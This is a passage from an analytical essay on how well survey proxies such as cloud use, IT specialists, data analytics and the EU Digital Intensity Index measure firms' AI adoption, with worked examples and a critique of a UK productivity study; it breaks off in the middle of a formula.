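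About 50% of Danish firms used generative AI in autumn 2024, compared with 31% for core AI across the two surveys. Pulito and colleagues attribute the gap to generative AI's lower barriers, and add that its higher rate may include employees' use of public tools such as ChatGPT on their own initiative.

After accounting for size, industry and other characteristics, the researchers also find that firms with more university graduates in STEM subjects are more likely to use core AI, while firms with more graduates in other subjects are more likely to use generative AI. In the detailed results, however, graduates in other subjects also predict core AI use, and the link between STEM graduates and core AI is no longer statistically significant once the researchers also account for the shares of women and immigrants among employees. The result for generative AI matters more here, because a proxy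 based on IT specialists would not count graduates in subjects such as law or marketing.

Usage records show the same pattern inside firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and two academics under contract to the company, examines organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally managed workplace product. Six months after the purchase, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users in the average organisation. Executives, founders and partners made up 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each.

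Job titles were missing for many users, so the true share of technical staff could be higher. The records also don't show how many technical employees each organisation has. If they were 5% of all employees, their 11% share of users would mean they were more likely than their colleagues to use the product. Still, technical staff are a minority of the identified users, and a firm could use the product heavily without employing any.

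Past investment is linked to whether firms buy generative AI, but the evidence for using earlier IT investment as a proxy is weak. Chatterji and colleagues compare listed American companies' adoption in 2024 and 2025 with the investment each had accumulated by 2021. Adoption was most clearly linked to spending on sales, administration and management. Companies with about 2.7 times as much of this spending per employee were two percentage points more likely to adopt. The corresponding difference for software was 0.8 points. Both estimates became too imprecise to rely on when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries. The comparison is also blurred because companies that use a competing AI product count as non-adopters.

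The link with cloud services seems to have lasted better, at least until 2024. In Denmark, firms that rated the cloud as important were more likely to use both core and generative AI, but no more likely to use robots, automated storage and similar technologies. In Italy, Bencivelli and colleagues find that firms using the cloud in 2020 were more likely than others to use generative AI in 2024.

The Italian result depends on when firms were asked about cloud use. In 2020, when 28% of firms used the cloud, those with more structured management were more likely to use it. By 2024, when 52% did, this was no longer true, probably because cloud services had become standard. Firms that reported using the cloud in 2020 were therefore early adopters of new technology, and such firms tend to adopt AI early too, whereas a recent "yes" indicates only ordinary IT. Researchers who can link surveys from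 different years may be able to predict today's AI use better from the 2020 answer than from the current one.

Generative AI can make a proxy look better on one measure while it gets worse on another. Suppose 18 of 100 firms employ IT specialists. At first, eight firms use AI, and five of those have specialists. Then 12 more firms start using chatbots, and only two of them have specialists. The share of specialist firms that use AI rises from five in 18 (28%) to seven in 18 (39%) because AI has become more common. But the proxy now identifies only seven of the 20 AI users (35%), down from five of eight (63%). Because the number of firms with specialists hasn't changed, a researcher who tracked AI with this proxy would report an adoption rate of 18% both times, while the true rate rose from 8% to 20%.

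## What do questions about data practices reveal about AI use?

Questions about data practices cover what a firm does with its information, whereas questions about cloud services and IT specialists cover what it has. Data practices should be more closely linked to AI use, because machine learning needs data. But firms can do a great deal with data without AI. For example, a joinery might have ten years of records of the hours and timber that each job took. If the owner puts them into a spreadsheet, finds that curved staircases are losing money and raises the price, she has collected, stored and analysed data and based a decision on them without using AI.

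Surveys have different items for these four practices:

| Practice | Survey items | What remains unknown after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Number of performance indicators a factory tracks (US) | Whether anyone looks at them |
| Holding large or varied data | How much data managers have available for decisions (US); buying access to big data (older EU surveys) | Whether anyone analyses them |
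| Analysing data | Big-data analysis and data analytics (EU); predictive analytics (US) | Whether the method is AI |
| Basing decisions on the analysis | How far managers use data to support decisions (US) | Whether the analysis took more than a glance at a chart |

The current EU form mostly covers analysis. In its definition of data analytics, the aim is better decisions, but firms report only whether they do the analysis. The item closest to decision-making is business intelligence software, which STATEC describes as presenting findings in reports, dashboards or maps. Firms count as users even if their managers never look at the dashboards. In 2025, 11% of small EU firms and 69% of large ones used such software, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

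### How much data analysis is AI?

Older Spanish data give unusually direct evidence of how often big-data analysis involves AI, because firms that analysed big data also reported their methods. In results from the Spanish statistics office, INE, which match the EU's 2020 questions, 8.5% of firms analysed big data. Of these, 59% used machine learning, 19% used language processing or speech recognition, and 39% used other methods; firms could choose several. If each of these firms chose at least one, between 22% and 39% of them used no AI method.

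Big-data analysis was a fairly good sign of AI use, much better than the use of cloud services. It was a stronger sign in large firms. Among firms that analysed big data, 72% of large ones used machine learning, compared with 53% of small ones. Some firms may have overstated their use, since the line between machine learning and ordinary statistics is blurred and a simple regression could be called either.

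Answering yes to the broader data analytics question is a much weaker sign of AI use. In Estonia, 49% of firms analysed data in 2025 but only 4% used machine learning (Statistics Estonia, 2025), so at most about 8% of the firms that analysed data used machine learning to do it. The Spanish figures imply that between 3.7% and 5% of all firms used machine learning on big data, depending on whether the 59% covers only firms that did the analysis themselves. Machine learning was about as common in the two surveys, but the Estonian question also counted many firms that used simpler methods. The countries and years differ, so the wording doesn't explain the whole contrast, but it must explain a good part of it.

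The new wording also makes old forecasts hard to check. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2023), an EU website, reported a projection that, without additional investment, 34% of businesses would use big data by 2030. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) already puts firms' use of data analytics at 39.9%. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that firms passed the projected level years early.

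Reported rates can change strangely even under the name "data analytics". Estonia's rose from about 19% in 2023 to 49% in 2025. The office's leading analyst attributes the rise to a niche skill becoming a normal part of daily work. Over the same two years, Austria's rate rose only from 24% to 26%, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises*. Part of Estonia's increase may again be relabelling.

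### One activity, several boxes

Suppose a chain of shoe shops uses machine learning to predict which customers will come back. This one activity leads it to answer yes to four questions on STATEC's form. Two are in the data section, on data analytics and on analysing customer data. The other two are in the AI section, on using "Machine learning (e.g. deep learning) for data analysis" and on using AI for marketing, where the examples include customer profiling.

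Other AI technologies overlap with data analytics. On STATEC's form, customer data include reviews, and social media data include comments, video and images. A firm that analyses thousands of reviews will probably use text mining, which is on the AI list. A factory that predicts breakdowns from sensor readings can report both data analytics and AI in production.

A loose definition of machine learning increases the overlap between reported data analytics and reported AI use. Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) describes machine learning to readers as "technology that analyses data", with deep learning as an example, but that description also fits a spreadsheet. If respondents understand the term this way, some firms that only use ordinary statistics will report both.

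In 2020, Eurostat's AI rate included answers about big data. *Artificial intelligence in EU enterprises*, a page by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports a rate of 7%. It also reports that 2% of firms used machine learning to analyse big data and 1% used language or speech technology to do so. Comparing AI use with big-data analysis that year therefore meant partly comparing the big-data answers with themselves. In 2021, a separate AI list let firms report machine learning without big data.

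This double counting can create a correlation between data analytics and AI use. In a hypothetical sample of 100 firms, ten use machine learning to analyse data, so they answer yes to both questions. Even if, among the other 90, firms that analyse data are no more likely to use AI than firms that don't, the two answers will be correlated across the whole sample.

| | Analyses data | Does not |
|---|---|---|
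| Uses machine learning for data analysis | 10 | 0 |
| Uses only other AI | 3 | 6 |
| Uses no AI | 27 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |
| Share using any AI | 33% | 10% |

Firms that analyse data appear more than three times as likely to use AI as firms that do not. Without the ten machine-learning firms, the share using AI is 10% in both groups (3 of the 30 firms that analyse data and 6 of the 60 that do not).

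The effect is smaller where machine learning makes up less of AI use. In Estonia, 22% of firms used AI in 2025, and text generators (15%) and text mining (12%) were far more common than machine learning. Repeating the calculation with Estonia's totals gives AI rates of 25% among firms that analyse data and 19% among those that don't. If the real gap is much wider, double-counting machine learning can't be the only cause.

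A researcher with individual firms' answers can make the comparison with and without the firms that use machine learning. Excluding them probably makes the gap too small, since some firms will have adopted machine learning because they already analysed data. But if no gap remains, the original correlation is poor evidence that analysing data leads firms to adopt AI.

### Data-driven decisions in American factories

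Some economists study data practices in their own right. *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2016) uses a management survey that the Census Bureau attached to its yearly survey of manufacturers. Respondents reported their plants' practices for 2010 and, from memory, for 2005.

A plant counted as data-driven if it met three conditions. It placed itself in the top two of five categories for both the availability of data and the use of data in decisions. It tracked at least ten performance indicators, such as cost or waste. It also had both short-term and long-term targets, which give managers something to compare the data with.

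None of these conditions concerns the method of analysis, so a plant can qualify if its manager writes ten indicators on a whiteboard every morning and acts on them. Tracking only nine indicators would disqualify a plant even if it used image recognition to inspect its welds.

Among roughly 18,000 plants with data for both years, the share that qualified rose from 11% to 30%. It rose from 13% to 34% among plants belonging to larger firms, and from 5% to 15% among single-plant firms. Adoption was correlated with size, IT investment and worker education, as AI adoption is. These shared factors alone will produce some correlation between data-driven management and AI use.

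Results also varied with who filled in the form. Among plants that weren't yet data-driven in 2005, those where the chief executive answered were seven percentage points less likely to have become so by 2010, after accounting for size and other characteristics. Brynjolfsson and McElheran suggest that chief executives may rely less on data because their decisions are less routine. Chief executives may also describe the same plant differently than a plant manager would.

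The companion working paper, *Data in Action* (2016), uses fixed effects, a method that compares each plant with itself over time. It finds that plants that became data-driven between 2005 and 2010 had about 3% more value added than non-adopters with the same inputs. Performance improved only after adoption, which is consistent with a causal effect. The gain was concentrated among single-plant firms and shrank over time.

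### Predictive analytics and its complements

The 2015 edition of the survey came closer to asking about AI. It asked how often, from never to daily, plants relied on predictive analytics, defined as "statistical models that provide forecasts" of, for example, demand or production. In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) analysed answers from more than 30,000 plants. The plants again described an earlier year, 2010, from memory.

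Among plants with data for both years, 73% used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% in 2015, mostly once a year or once a month. Machine learning was still rare in American firms in 2018, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. If 5% of plants had used it in 2015 and all of them had reported predictive analytics, only about 6% of the plants reporting predictive analytics would have been using machine learning. So although forecasting is the business task machine learning is best known for, plants that reported predictive analytics were almost always using ordinary statistics.

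Plants that used predictive analytics had 2.9% higher sales than plants in the same narrow industry with the same basic inputs. After the researchers also accounted for IT, education, production design and management practices, the difference was 1.5%, or about $464,000 a year for the average plant. Few plants started or stopped using predictive analytics between 2010 and 2015, so the researchers had to rely mainly on comparisons between plants. These comparisons leave more room for unmeasured differences than the fixed-effects design does.

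They offer two kinds of evidence that the analytics caused the gain. Early adopters were ahead of non-adopters from 2010 onwards, while plants that adopted between 2010 and 2015 pulled ahead only from 2014. The researchers also used the fact that regulators require a quarter of plants to record certain data, for example on emissions or injuries. These plants used more predictive analytics for a reason unrelated to expected profits, so the researchers could use their sales to estimate its effect. This method gave an estimated gain of 5.1% for each step up in frequency, such as from yearly to monthly use, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary comparison.

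The regulatory evidence depends on the assumption that required record-keeping affects productivity only through predictive analytics. That is doubtful, because collecting data can help by itself. In the researchers' own example, the aluminium company Alcoa began to gather data on accidents, learned a lot about its equipment and working practices, and became more productive. If a manager spots a failing machine in the safety records and repairs it, the estimate includes the gain in the effect of predictive analytics even if nobody made a forecast. The timing evidence is more convincing, though it is rough because the exact year of adoption is unknown.

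The gains from predictive analytics also varied widely between plants. They occurred mainly in plants that had at least one complement, meaning something that makes the analytics more valuable.

| Complement | Gain in plants that have it | Gain in plants that don't |
|---|---|---|
| IT capital in the top tenth | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of graduates in the top quarter | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production designed for steady flow | 3.1% | 0.1% |

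None of the gains in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The mechanism is plausible: computers and sensors supply the data, educated workers use forecasts to make decisions, and steady production makes past data more useful for prediction. The evidence is weakest for IT capital, where the difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10% level.

The three complements are much better indicators of which plants gain from predictive analytics than of which plants use it. Plants with all three were only 5.4 percentage points more likely to use it than plants with none. A researcher could therefore infer little about use from IT capital and education, even though both mattered for the gains.

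### Does the finding carry over to AI?

There is reason to expect AI to need complements too. Economists found the same pattern with computers and later with analytics, and a firm that forecasts demand with machine learning needs good records and capable staff just as much as one that uses a regression. For that kind of AI, the factory results are a reasonable starting point.

Findings about statistical forecasting are a poor guide to generative AI, which needs much less preparation. Steady production, for example, is irrelevant to drafting letters. Educated staff may still help, but possibly because they have more writing to do rather than because they can interpret a forecast. The evidence also covers only manufacturing, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that services may need different complements. Testing whether AI benefits only firms with high IT capital or many graduates requires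 data that record AI use directly. A study that simply assumes well-equipped firms are the ones gaining from AI would be relying on a result about statistical forecasts.

### What a yes supports

A yes answer to a question about data analytics is good evidence that a firm uses its data systematically, often with ordinary statistics or a spreadsheet, but weak evidence that it uses AI. In the EU, 39.9% of firms analyse data and 20% use AI, so at most about half of the firms that analyse data can be AI users. The share is lower if any AI users don't analyse data.

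In 2025, 30% of Austrian firms used AI and 26% used data analytics, so at least four in every 30 AI users did not report using data analytics. AI use had risen by ten percentage points in one year, while use of data analytics had risen by two points in two years.

Answers about data practices are more defensible as a measure of readiness for AI than of AI use, provided the researcher specifies the type of AI. A firm with organised records and people who analyse them has done much of the preparation for machine learning, but researchers can infer little from those practices about whether its staff will start using a text generator. A test of readiness should exclude firms that already used AI when they answered the data question.

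The old follow-up question about methods was the most useful data question for identifying AI, because it distinguished machine learning from other methods among firms that analysed data. STATEC's 2025 form has no such follow-up, so researchers have to look for machine learning in the AI section, and then they no longer need the data question as a proxy.

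## Do composite digital scores measure adoption better than single questions?

Cloud use, IT specialists and data analytics each identify AI users poorly, but a composite score that adds several such answers together might work better. The main European example is the Digital Intensity Index, which Eurostat has calculated from the ICT survey since 2015. The EU uses it to track a legal target that more than 90% of small and medium-sized firms reach at least a basic level of digital intensity by 2030.

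### Twelve items, one point each

A firm gets one point for each of 12 items that apply to it. Eurostat (2024) then sorts the totals into four levels: very low (0 to 3 points), low (4 to 6), high (7 to 9) and very high (10 to 12). "At least basic" means four points or more, so it includes the firms that Eurostat labels "low".

The 2025 version is the latest published, and the European Commission's *DESI 2026 methodological note* (2026) lists its items. The table scores two invented firms on those items. One is the joinery, assuming that its chatbot processes language, that the firm has a social media account, and that the owner analyses old quotes in a spreadsheet. The other is a 15-employee toy shop that sells through its own website and uses no AI.

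| Item in 2025 | Joinery | Toy shop |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of staff use computers with internet access for work | 0 | 1 |
| Fastest fixed connection has a contracted speed of at least 30 Mb/s | 1 | 1 |
| E-commerce makes up at least 1% of turnover | 0 | 1 |
| Web sales exceed 1% of turnover, and more than 10% of them go to consumers | 0 | 1 |
| Buys any cloud service | 1 | 0 |
| Buys intermediate or sophisticated cloud services | 0 | 0 |
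| Has a website | 1 | 1 |
| Uses social media | 1 | 1 |
| Does data analytics, or has it done by others | 1 | 0 |
| Uses any AI technology | 1 | 0 |
| Shares information between departments through resource-planning software | 0 | 0 |
| Uses customer-relations software | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** |

Both firms have six points and a low level of digital intensity, so a researcher with only the totals couldn't tell which one uses AI. The levels may not show changes in AI use either. If the joinery cancelled its chatbot, it would drop to five points and stay at the same level, but the toy shop would reach seven and become a "high" firm if it started using a text generator.

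Some activities earn more than one point. A firm that gets the point for web sales always gets the e-commerce point too, and a firm with the more advanced cloud services gets both cloud points. Customer-relations software bought as a cloud service earns three points, because it counts as cloud, as advanced cloud and as customer-relations software. A firm with that one subscription and an ordinary 30 Mb/s connection reaches the basic level. But a firm gets only one point for AI, whether it uses one AI technology or all eight.

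In 2025, 72% of EU firms reached the basic level, according to Eurostat. The share was 96% among large firms and 71% among small and medium-sized firms, for which it ranged from 38% in Bulgaria to 94% in Finland. Since 20% of all firms used AI, at most 28% of the firms at the basic level could have used it. The corresponding limit for cloud buyers was 38%, so reaching the basic level has even less potential than buying cloud services as an indicator of AI use.

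A stricter threshold helps somewhat. Among small and medium-sized firms, 36% scored at least seven points and 19% used AI, so up to 53% of those high scorers could have used AI. But a firm can score 11 points without using AI.

### When the list changes

The law defines digital intensity by the number of technologies a firm uses, but it doesn't fix the list. Eurostat can only include items that are in each year's survey, so the list changes as questions rotate. Only the first four items in the 2025 list (version III), which cover internet use, connection speed and online sales, are the same in version IV.

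The toy shop gets a point for each of the four, so it stays at the basic level under version IV whatever the other eight items are. The joinery gets only the point for connection speed and would need three more from the other items to do the same. Two firms that tie under one version can therefore be at different levels under the other, even if neither has changed.

The published rates for small and medium-sized firms are hard to explain by changes in adoption alone. The Commission's 2023 report, in a summary reprinted by IEU Monitoring, put the share with at least basic digital intensity at 69% on the latest data then available, probably from the 2022 survey. The share was 58% in the 2023 survey (Euronews, 2024) and 71% in the 2025 survey. It is unlikely that one in nine of these firms gave up enough technology to fall below the basic level and that even more then reached it two years later.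 The 2022 survey had no AI questions, so that year's index can't have included AI.

Eurostat warns that comparability over time "may be limited" because the index's composition varies, and grades the index as comparable over fewer than three data points. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) nevertheless compares 54.8% in 2021 with 71.4% in 2025 and reports progress of 30.2%. At least one item must have differed between those years, since the data analytics question replaced the big-data question only in 2023. Some of the 16.6-point rise is surely real, but we can't tell how much from the totals.

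The 2026 survey contains all the questions behind the 2025 index, so Eurostat could avoid another break by calculating the same version two years running. If Eurostat also introduces a different list, calculating both versions from the same answers would show how much of a change in the rate comes from the list.

### Is one of the three enough for the 75% target?

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) sets a second EU target for firms' technology, which is for at least 75% of firms to have taken up "one or more" of cloud computing services, big data and artificial intelligence by 2030. An earlier European Commission text joined the three with "and", which suggests that a firm would need all of them.

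The European Commission measures cloud use more narrowly than the target's wording suggests. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023) counts only six services: accounting, resource-planning, customer-relations and security software, database hosting, and platforms for developing applications. E-mail, office software, file storage and rented computing power don't count. The joinery's cloud storage therefore wouldn't qualify it, but its chatbot would. The owner's spreadsheet would too, because the indicator now covers data analytics instead of big data.

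An "or" rule counts firms that use at least one of the technologies, and an "and" rule counts firms that use all of them. The next table applies both rules to 100 invented firms. At the start, 50 buy qualifying cloud services, 30 of those also analyse data, and 20 of those 30 also use AI.

| | Cloud | Data analytics | AI | At least one ("or") | All three ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
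| 20 more of the cloud buyers adopt AI, including the other 10 that analyse data | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Instead, 25 firms with none of the three buy cloud services | 75 | 30 | 20 | 75 | 20 |

In the second row, AI use doubles but the "or" rate doesn't change. In the third, the country reaches the 75% target without any new users of AI or data analytics. The "or" rate is always at least as high as the rate for the most common technology, while the "and" rate can't exceed the rate for the least common one.

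In 2025, 46.7% of EU firms bought qualifying cloud services, 39.9% did data analytics and 20.0% used AI. These totals alone put the "or" rate between 46.7% and 100%, and the "and" rate between zero and 20.0%. If the three were independent of each other, the share of firms with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.467) × (1 − 0.399) × (1 − 0.200) = 74.4%,

almost exactly the target. The true rate is probably lower, because firms that use one of these technologies tend to use the others as well, which leaves more firms with none. Under an "and" rule, the EU would have been at least 55 points short.

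AI isn't always the least used of the three technologies. Statistics Finland found that 51% of firms did data analytics in 2026, while 55% used AI and 85% bought some kind of cloud service. The share of firms using all three (the "and" rate) could therefore be at most 51%. On the plain wording of the law, Finland passes 75% on cloud services alone.

A combined rate also hides which technology is growing. The Commission's 2023 report projected that without further investment, 66% of firms would use the cloud and 20% would use AI by 2030. AI use reached 20% in 2025, while cloud use was still about 19 percentage points below its projection. The Commission also publishes the separate rates, so this matters mostly when people quote the combined rate alone.

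The law required the Commission to review the targets by 30 June 2026. In its report that month, the Commission said it planned to review them later in the year and might change them.

### What adding up gains and loses

The statistical argument for a composite is that errors in single answers partly cancel out. Suppose a firm uses six of the 12 technologies and each of its answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Its total will be within one point of the true score 87% of the time, because a forgotten technology often offsets one ticked by mistake. It will score below four less than 1% of the time.

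Mistakes cancel out less well for other firms. A firm with none of the technologies can only make mistakes that raise its score, so at the same error rate it would report 1.2 points on average. The firm with six points is also just below the "high" level and has a 29% chance of being wrongly placed in it. Mistakes also don't cancel out if an accountant who knows little about the firm's IT gets several answers wrong in the same direction.

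A composite helps policymakers by giving each country one number to compare and improve. It also measures breadth of adoption, which a single question can't. A ministry that wants to know which regions or industries have little digital technology of any kind can learn more from the index than from the AI rate.

But fewer errors in the total don't make it a better measure of AI adoption. Averaging reduces random errors in the count of technologies a firm has, while a researcher studying AI wants to know whether the firm has AI. In 2025, the AI answer was already one of the 12 in the total, so combining it with the other 11 could only obscure it. In a year without an AI question, the total is just another proxy for AI adoption.

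The equal weights are also hard to defend. There is no obvious reason why a social media account should count as much as AI, or why online sales to consumers should count twice.

### Choosing the weights, or estimating them

Crespi, Menghini and colleagues (2026), in *How to assess firms' digitalisation*, criticise the Eurostat index for its changing list and for leaving out skills and infrastructure. The second criticism is only partly right for the 2025 version, which includes connection speed. They propose an alternative for Italian firms, microDESI, which runs from 0 to 1:

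microDESI = (*T* + *C* + *D* + *G*) / 4.

*T* is half a point if the firm gives IT training to specialists, plus half a point if it gives IT training to other staff. *C* is 1 if the firm has a connection of at least 100 Mb/s and 0 otherwise. *D* is the share of a list of technologies that the firm uses, and *G* is the share of 12 online public services that it uses without problems.

The researchers chose these weights to match the Commission's country-level index. Adopting one more of the nine technologies they list raises a firm's score by 1/9 × 1/4, or 0.028. Upgrading to a fast connection raises it by 0.25, as much as adopting all nine. In data on about 6,700 firms, the average score rose from 0.29 in 2018 to 0.39 in 2020. Faster connections account for about half of that rise, and wider use of the technologies for only about a sixth.

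The constant list of nine technologies also leaves out AI, because Crespi and colleagues put comparability ahead of covering the newest technologies. They couldn't extend the series to recent years because the Italian survey had changed its sampling unit from the firm to the enterprise group.

Researchers can instead estimate the weights from the data. Principal component analysis puts the answers on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between firms. Items that are more strongly correlated with the others tend to get larger weights. Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that each answer reflects an unobserved characteristic, such as digital readiness, plus something specific to that item.

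Suppose the correlation between cloud use and data analytics is 0.5, and the correlation of AI with each of them is 0.2. In the first principal component, cloud use and data analytics each get 38% of the total weight, and AI gets 24%. AI gets less because it is less closely related to the other two than they are to each other, though it may be the technology the researcher cares about most. If all three correlations were 0.5 a few years later, each technology would get a third of the weight. Using the new weights would change firms' scores even if their answers had stayed the same, much as changing the list of items does. Fixing the weights in a base year prevents this, but the researcher has to choose the year.

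BBVA Research's *DiGiX 2026* ranks countries by digitisation using principal component analysis in two stages, so that the weights don't depend on "arbitrary assumptions". These weights may not suit a survey of firms. Countries where many firms use the cloud may also have many firms that use AI, even if cloud buyers within each country are no more likely than other firms to use AI. Researchers would have to estimate the weights from individual firms' answers, and the score would still measure what the survey items have in common, not AI use.

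## What happens when a proxy replaces AI in a productivity study?

Hainsworth used British data for 2015 to 2019 to study whether AI makes firms more productive, and reported in the abstract "no statistically significant impact of AI adoption on labour productivity". The regression behind that statement used a big-data variable in place of AI, because the survey had asked about AI only in 2019. The data predate generative AI, so the results are a poor guide to firms today. But Hainsworth published every regression, so we can work out how large an AI effect the study could have missed.

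### Who counted as an AI user

Of the 6,468 firms in the 2019 survey, 684 (11%) counted as AI users. This figure describes the sample, which contained many large firms, and is not an adoption rate for Britain. AI users had 1,765 employees on average, compared with 318 for other firms. The share of AI users was 3.5% among the smallest firms and 21% among large ones. The Office for National Statistics' *E-commerce and ICT activity, UK* (2021) warns that low response in 2019 made the results for firms with fewer than ten employees less reliable.

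Hainsworth counted a firm as an AI user if it said yes to any of four items: machine learning, language processing, "other methods of big data analysis" and customer-service chatbots. The third item need not involve AI. Among the AI users, 35% had chatbots, 12% used other big-data methods, 10% used machine learning and 6% used language processing. Those shares add up to 63%, so at least 37% of the AI users reported none of the four, which implies that there was a fifth item.

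Those firms presumably counted as AI users because another business did the work for them, which 66% of AI users reported. The closest question in the ONS questionnaire is whether another business analysed big data for the firm. A shop whose marketing agency analysed its customers' locations could therefore count as an AI user in this study, even if the agency used only ordinary statistics.

A firm meets the proxy if it answered yes to any of the form's four sources of big data. The proxy overlaps with the AI variable because the form lists machine learning and language processing as methods of analysing big data. In Eurostat's *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2020* (2020), the EU's model form for the same year, only firms that had ticked a data source went on to the question about methods. If the British form did the same, every firm that reported machine learning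 automatically met the proxy too. This automatic overlap could affect at most 28% of the AI users, those who ticked one of the three methods. The proxy would miss an AI user such as a joinery with a chatbot and no big data.

Even with this overlap, the correlation between the two variables is only 0.31, so whether a firm analysed big data accounts for about a tenth of the variation in AI use (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

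### Which firms used AI in 2019

Hainsworth first used the proxies to predict AI use in a regression. The main version is a linear probability model, in which each coefficient is a difference in the probability of using AI. The coefficient of 0.172 for big data means that firms with big data were 17.2 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms without it that had the same turnover, employment and other indicators. As a check, Hainsworth estimated a probit model, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

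| Indicator | Linear coefficient | Standard error | Probit coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses big data | 0.172 | 0.010 | 0.894 |
| Personalised content on website | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.424 |
| Trains its IT specialists | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.243 |
| Buys cloud services | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.239 |
| Employs IT specialists | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.186 |

Every coefficient is statistically significant at the 1% level except the linear model's coefficient for IT specialists. Ignoring the small contribution of firm size, the linear model gives a 4% chance of using AI for a firm with cloud services and IT specialists but none of the other three indicators. The chance rises to 39% for a firm with all five, so even the best-equipped firms probably didn't use AI.

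The two models differ on IT specialists partly because, in the probit, the same characteristic can matter more for some firms than for others. For a firm with only cloud services, adding IT specialists raises the predicted chance of AI use from 3.2% to 4.7%. If the firm also has big data and personalised web content, the chance rises from 29% to 36%. The linear model summarises these differences in a single estimate of 1.3 points. The margin of error is 1.8 points, so the estimate doesn't show that specialists are irrelevant.

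The 0.013 coefficient for specialists compares only firms that employ specialists but don't train them with firms that have none. For firms that train specialists, both coefficients normally apply, giving 0.013 + 0.064 = 0.077. Hainsworth also left industry out of this regression, so some of the indicators may simply mark industries where AI was common.

Mistakes in the AI answers affect these coefficients too. If 2% of non-users wrongly say yes and 20% of users wrongly say no, and the mistakes are unrelated to firms' characteristics, every linear coefficient shrinks to 78% of its true value. A true difference of 0.22 would be estimated as 0.172.

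A probit is more sensitive to wrong answers. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, reports simulations in which wrong answers from as few as 2% of respondents caused significant bias. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, which checks survey answers about food stamps against government records, finds that even the signs and relative sizes of coefficients become unreliable when mistakes are related to respondents' characteristics. For example, an IT specialist may recognise AI in a program that an accountant would call software, in which case the coefficient for specialists partly measures who recognises AI.

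### The 35% result

Hainsworth studied productivity using the panel of 457 firms, which gives 2,285 yearly observations. The study measured productivity as turnover per employee. This is a crude measure because a wholesaler can have high turnover from reselling goods without adding much value.

The first productivity regression pools all the years and uses the AI variable itself. AI users' log productivity was 0.3 higher, which means 35% higher turnover per employee (e^0.3 = 1.35). The estimate stayed at 0.3 after Hainsworth controlled for size band, industry and cloud use. With a standard error of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 65% higher turnover per employee. When Hainsworth dropped observations with very high turnover, leaving 293 firms, the estimate fell to 0.1 without the controls and 0.2 with them. Only the second was significant, at the 10% level.

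The AI variable is each firm's 2019 answer, copied back to the four earlier years. German surveys suggest how many false positives this can create, meaning firms recorded as using AI before they did. *Cooperation and Capabilities Play Key Role in the Diffusion of AI*, from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, reports that about one in ten German firms used AI in 2021, almost twice as many as in 2019. Copying the 2021 answers back to 2019 would make almost half the recorded users false positives, assuming that no firm gave AI up. The share can be higher over longer periods. The German development bank KfW (2026) found that the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4% in 2016–18 to 20% in 2022–24. Under the same assumption, copying the later answers back to the earlier period would make four in five recorded users false positives.

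The 35% is therefore those firms' average lead over five years, including years before some of them had adopted. If they were already ahead in 2015, the regression's estimate for AI includes an advantage that predates adoption.

Hainsworth could instead have used the 2019 answers to check whether productivity grew faster among AI users than among other firms between 2015 and 2019. That comparison needs only one AI answer per firm. It wouldn't prove that AI caused the growth, but it would remove any productivity lead that AI users already had in 2015.

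### The result near zero

Firm fixed effects would remove lasting differences between firms, but the copied AI answer never changes within a firm, so a model with those effects cannot estimate how AI relates to productivity. Hainsworth therefore replaced AI with the big-data variable, which does vary within firms.

The coefficient on big data was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.02, whether or not the regression controlled for size, industry, cloud use, IT training and personalised web content. A regression on year-to-year changes gave 0.002, with the same standard error. The abstract describes these results as the impact of AI adoption. In the conclusions, however, Hainsworth credits AI with a "significant positive effect on labour productivity" and reports no significant effect for big data. Hainsworth names the variables correctly there, but "effect" is too strong for a pooled comparison.

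In the pooled regression, firms with cloud services were about 22% more productive than firms without them, a difference significant at the 1% level. With firm fixed effects, the coefficient on cloud services fell from 0.2 to 0.002. Hainsworth points out that the AI result might shrink in the same way, but the data don't allow that test.

The regressions with lagged productivity make that more likely. Hainsworth ran them to give AI one or two years to take effect, but the lag appears to run in the wrong direction. The big-data questions were in the 2015 and 2019 surveys, and Hainsworth filled the gap by copying the 2015 answers forward to 2018. If the regressions had paired each year's answer with later productivity, they would have used only the identical answers for 2015 to 2018, and there would again have been no changes in the answers for a fixed-effects regression to compare. Since the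 paper reports estimates, the lagged regressions must pair each answer with productivity one or two years earlier.

On that reading, the pooled regression with the two-year lag compares firms' productivity over 2015–2017, and it gives the same estimate, 0.3. Firms that used AI in 2019 were so already about 35% ahead several years before they answered the question. Some may have been using AI by then, but a lead that is just as large in the early years looks more like a lasting difference between firms than the result of growing AI use.

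### How much of an AI effect would the proxy pick up?

Suppose that AI raises a firm's log productivity by β, and that big data matters for productivity only because firms with big data are more likely to use AI. Let *p*₁ be the share of firms with big data that use AI, and *p*₀ the share of firms without it that do. On average, AI adds β*p*₁ to productivity in the first group and β*p*₀ in the second. The coefficient on the proxy is the difference:

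proxy coefficient = β × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

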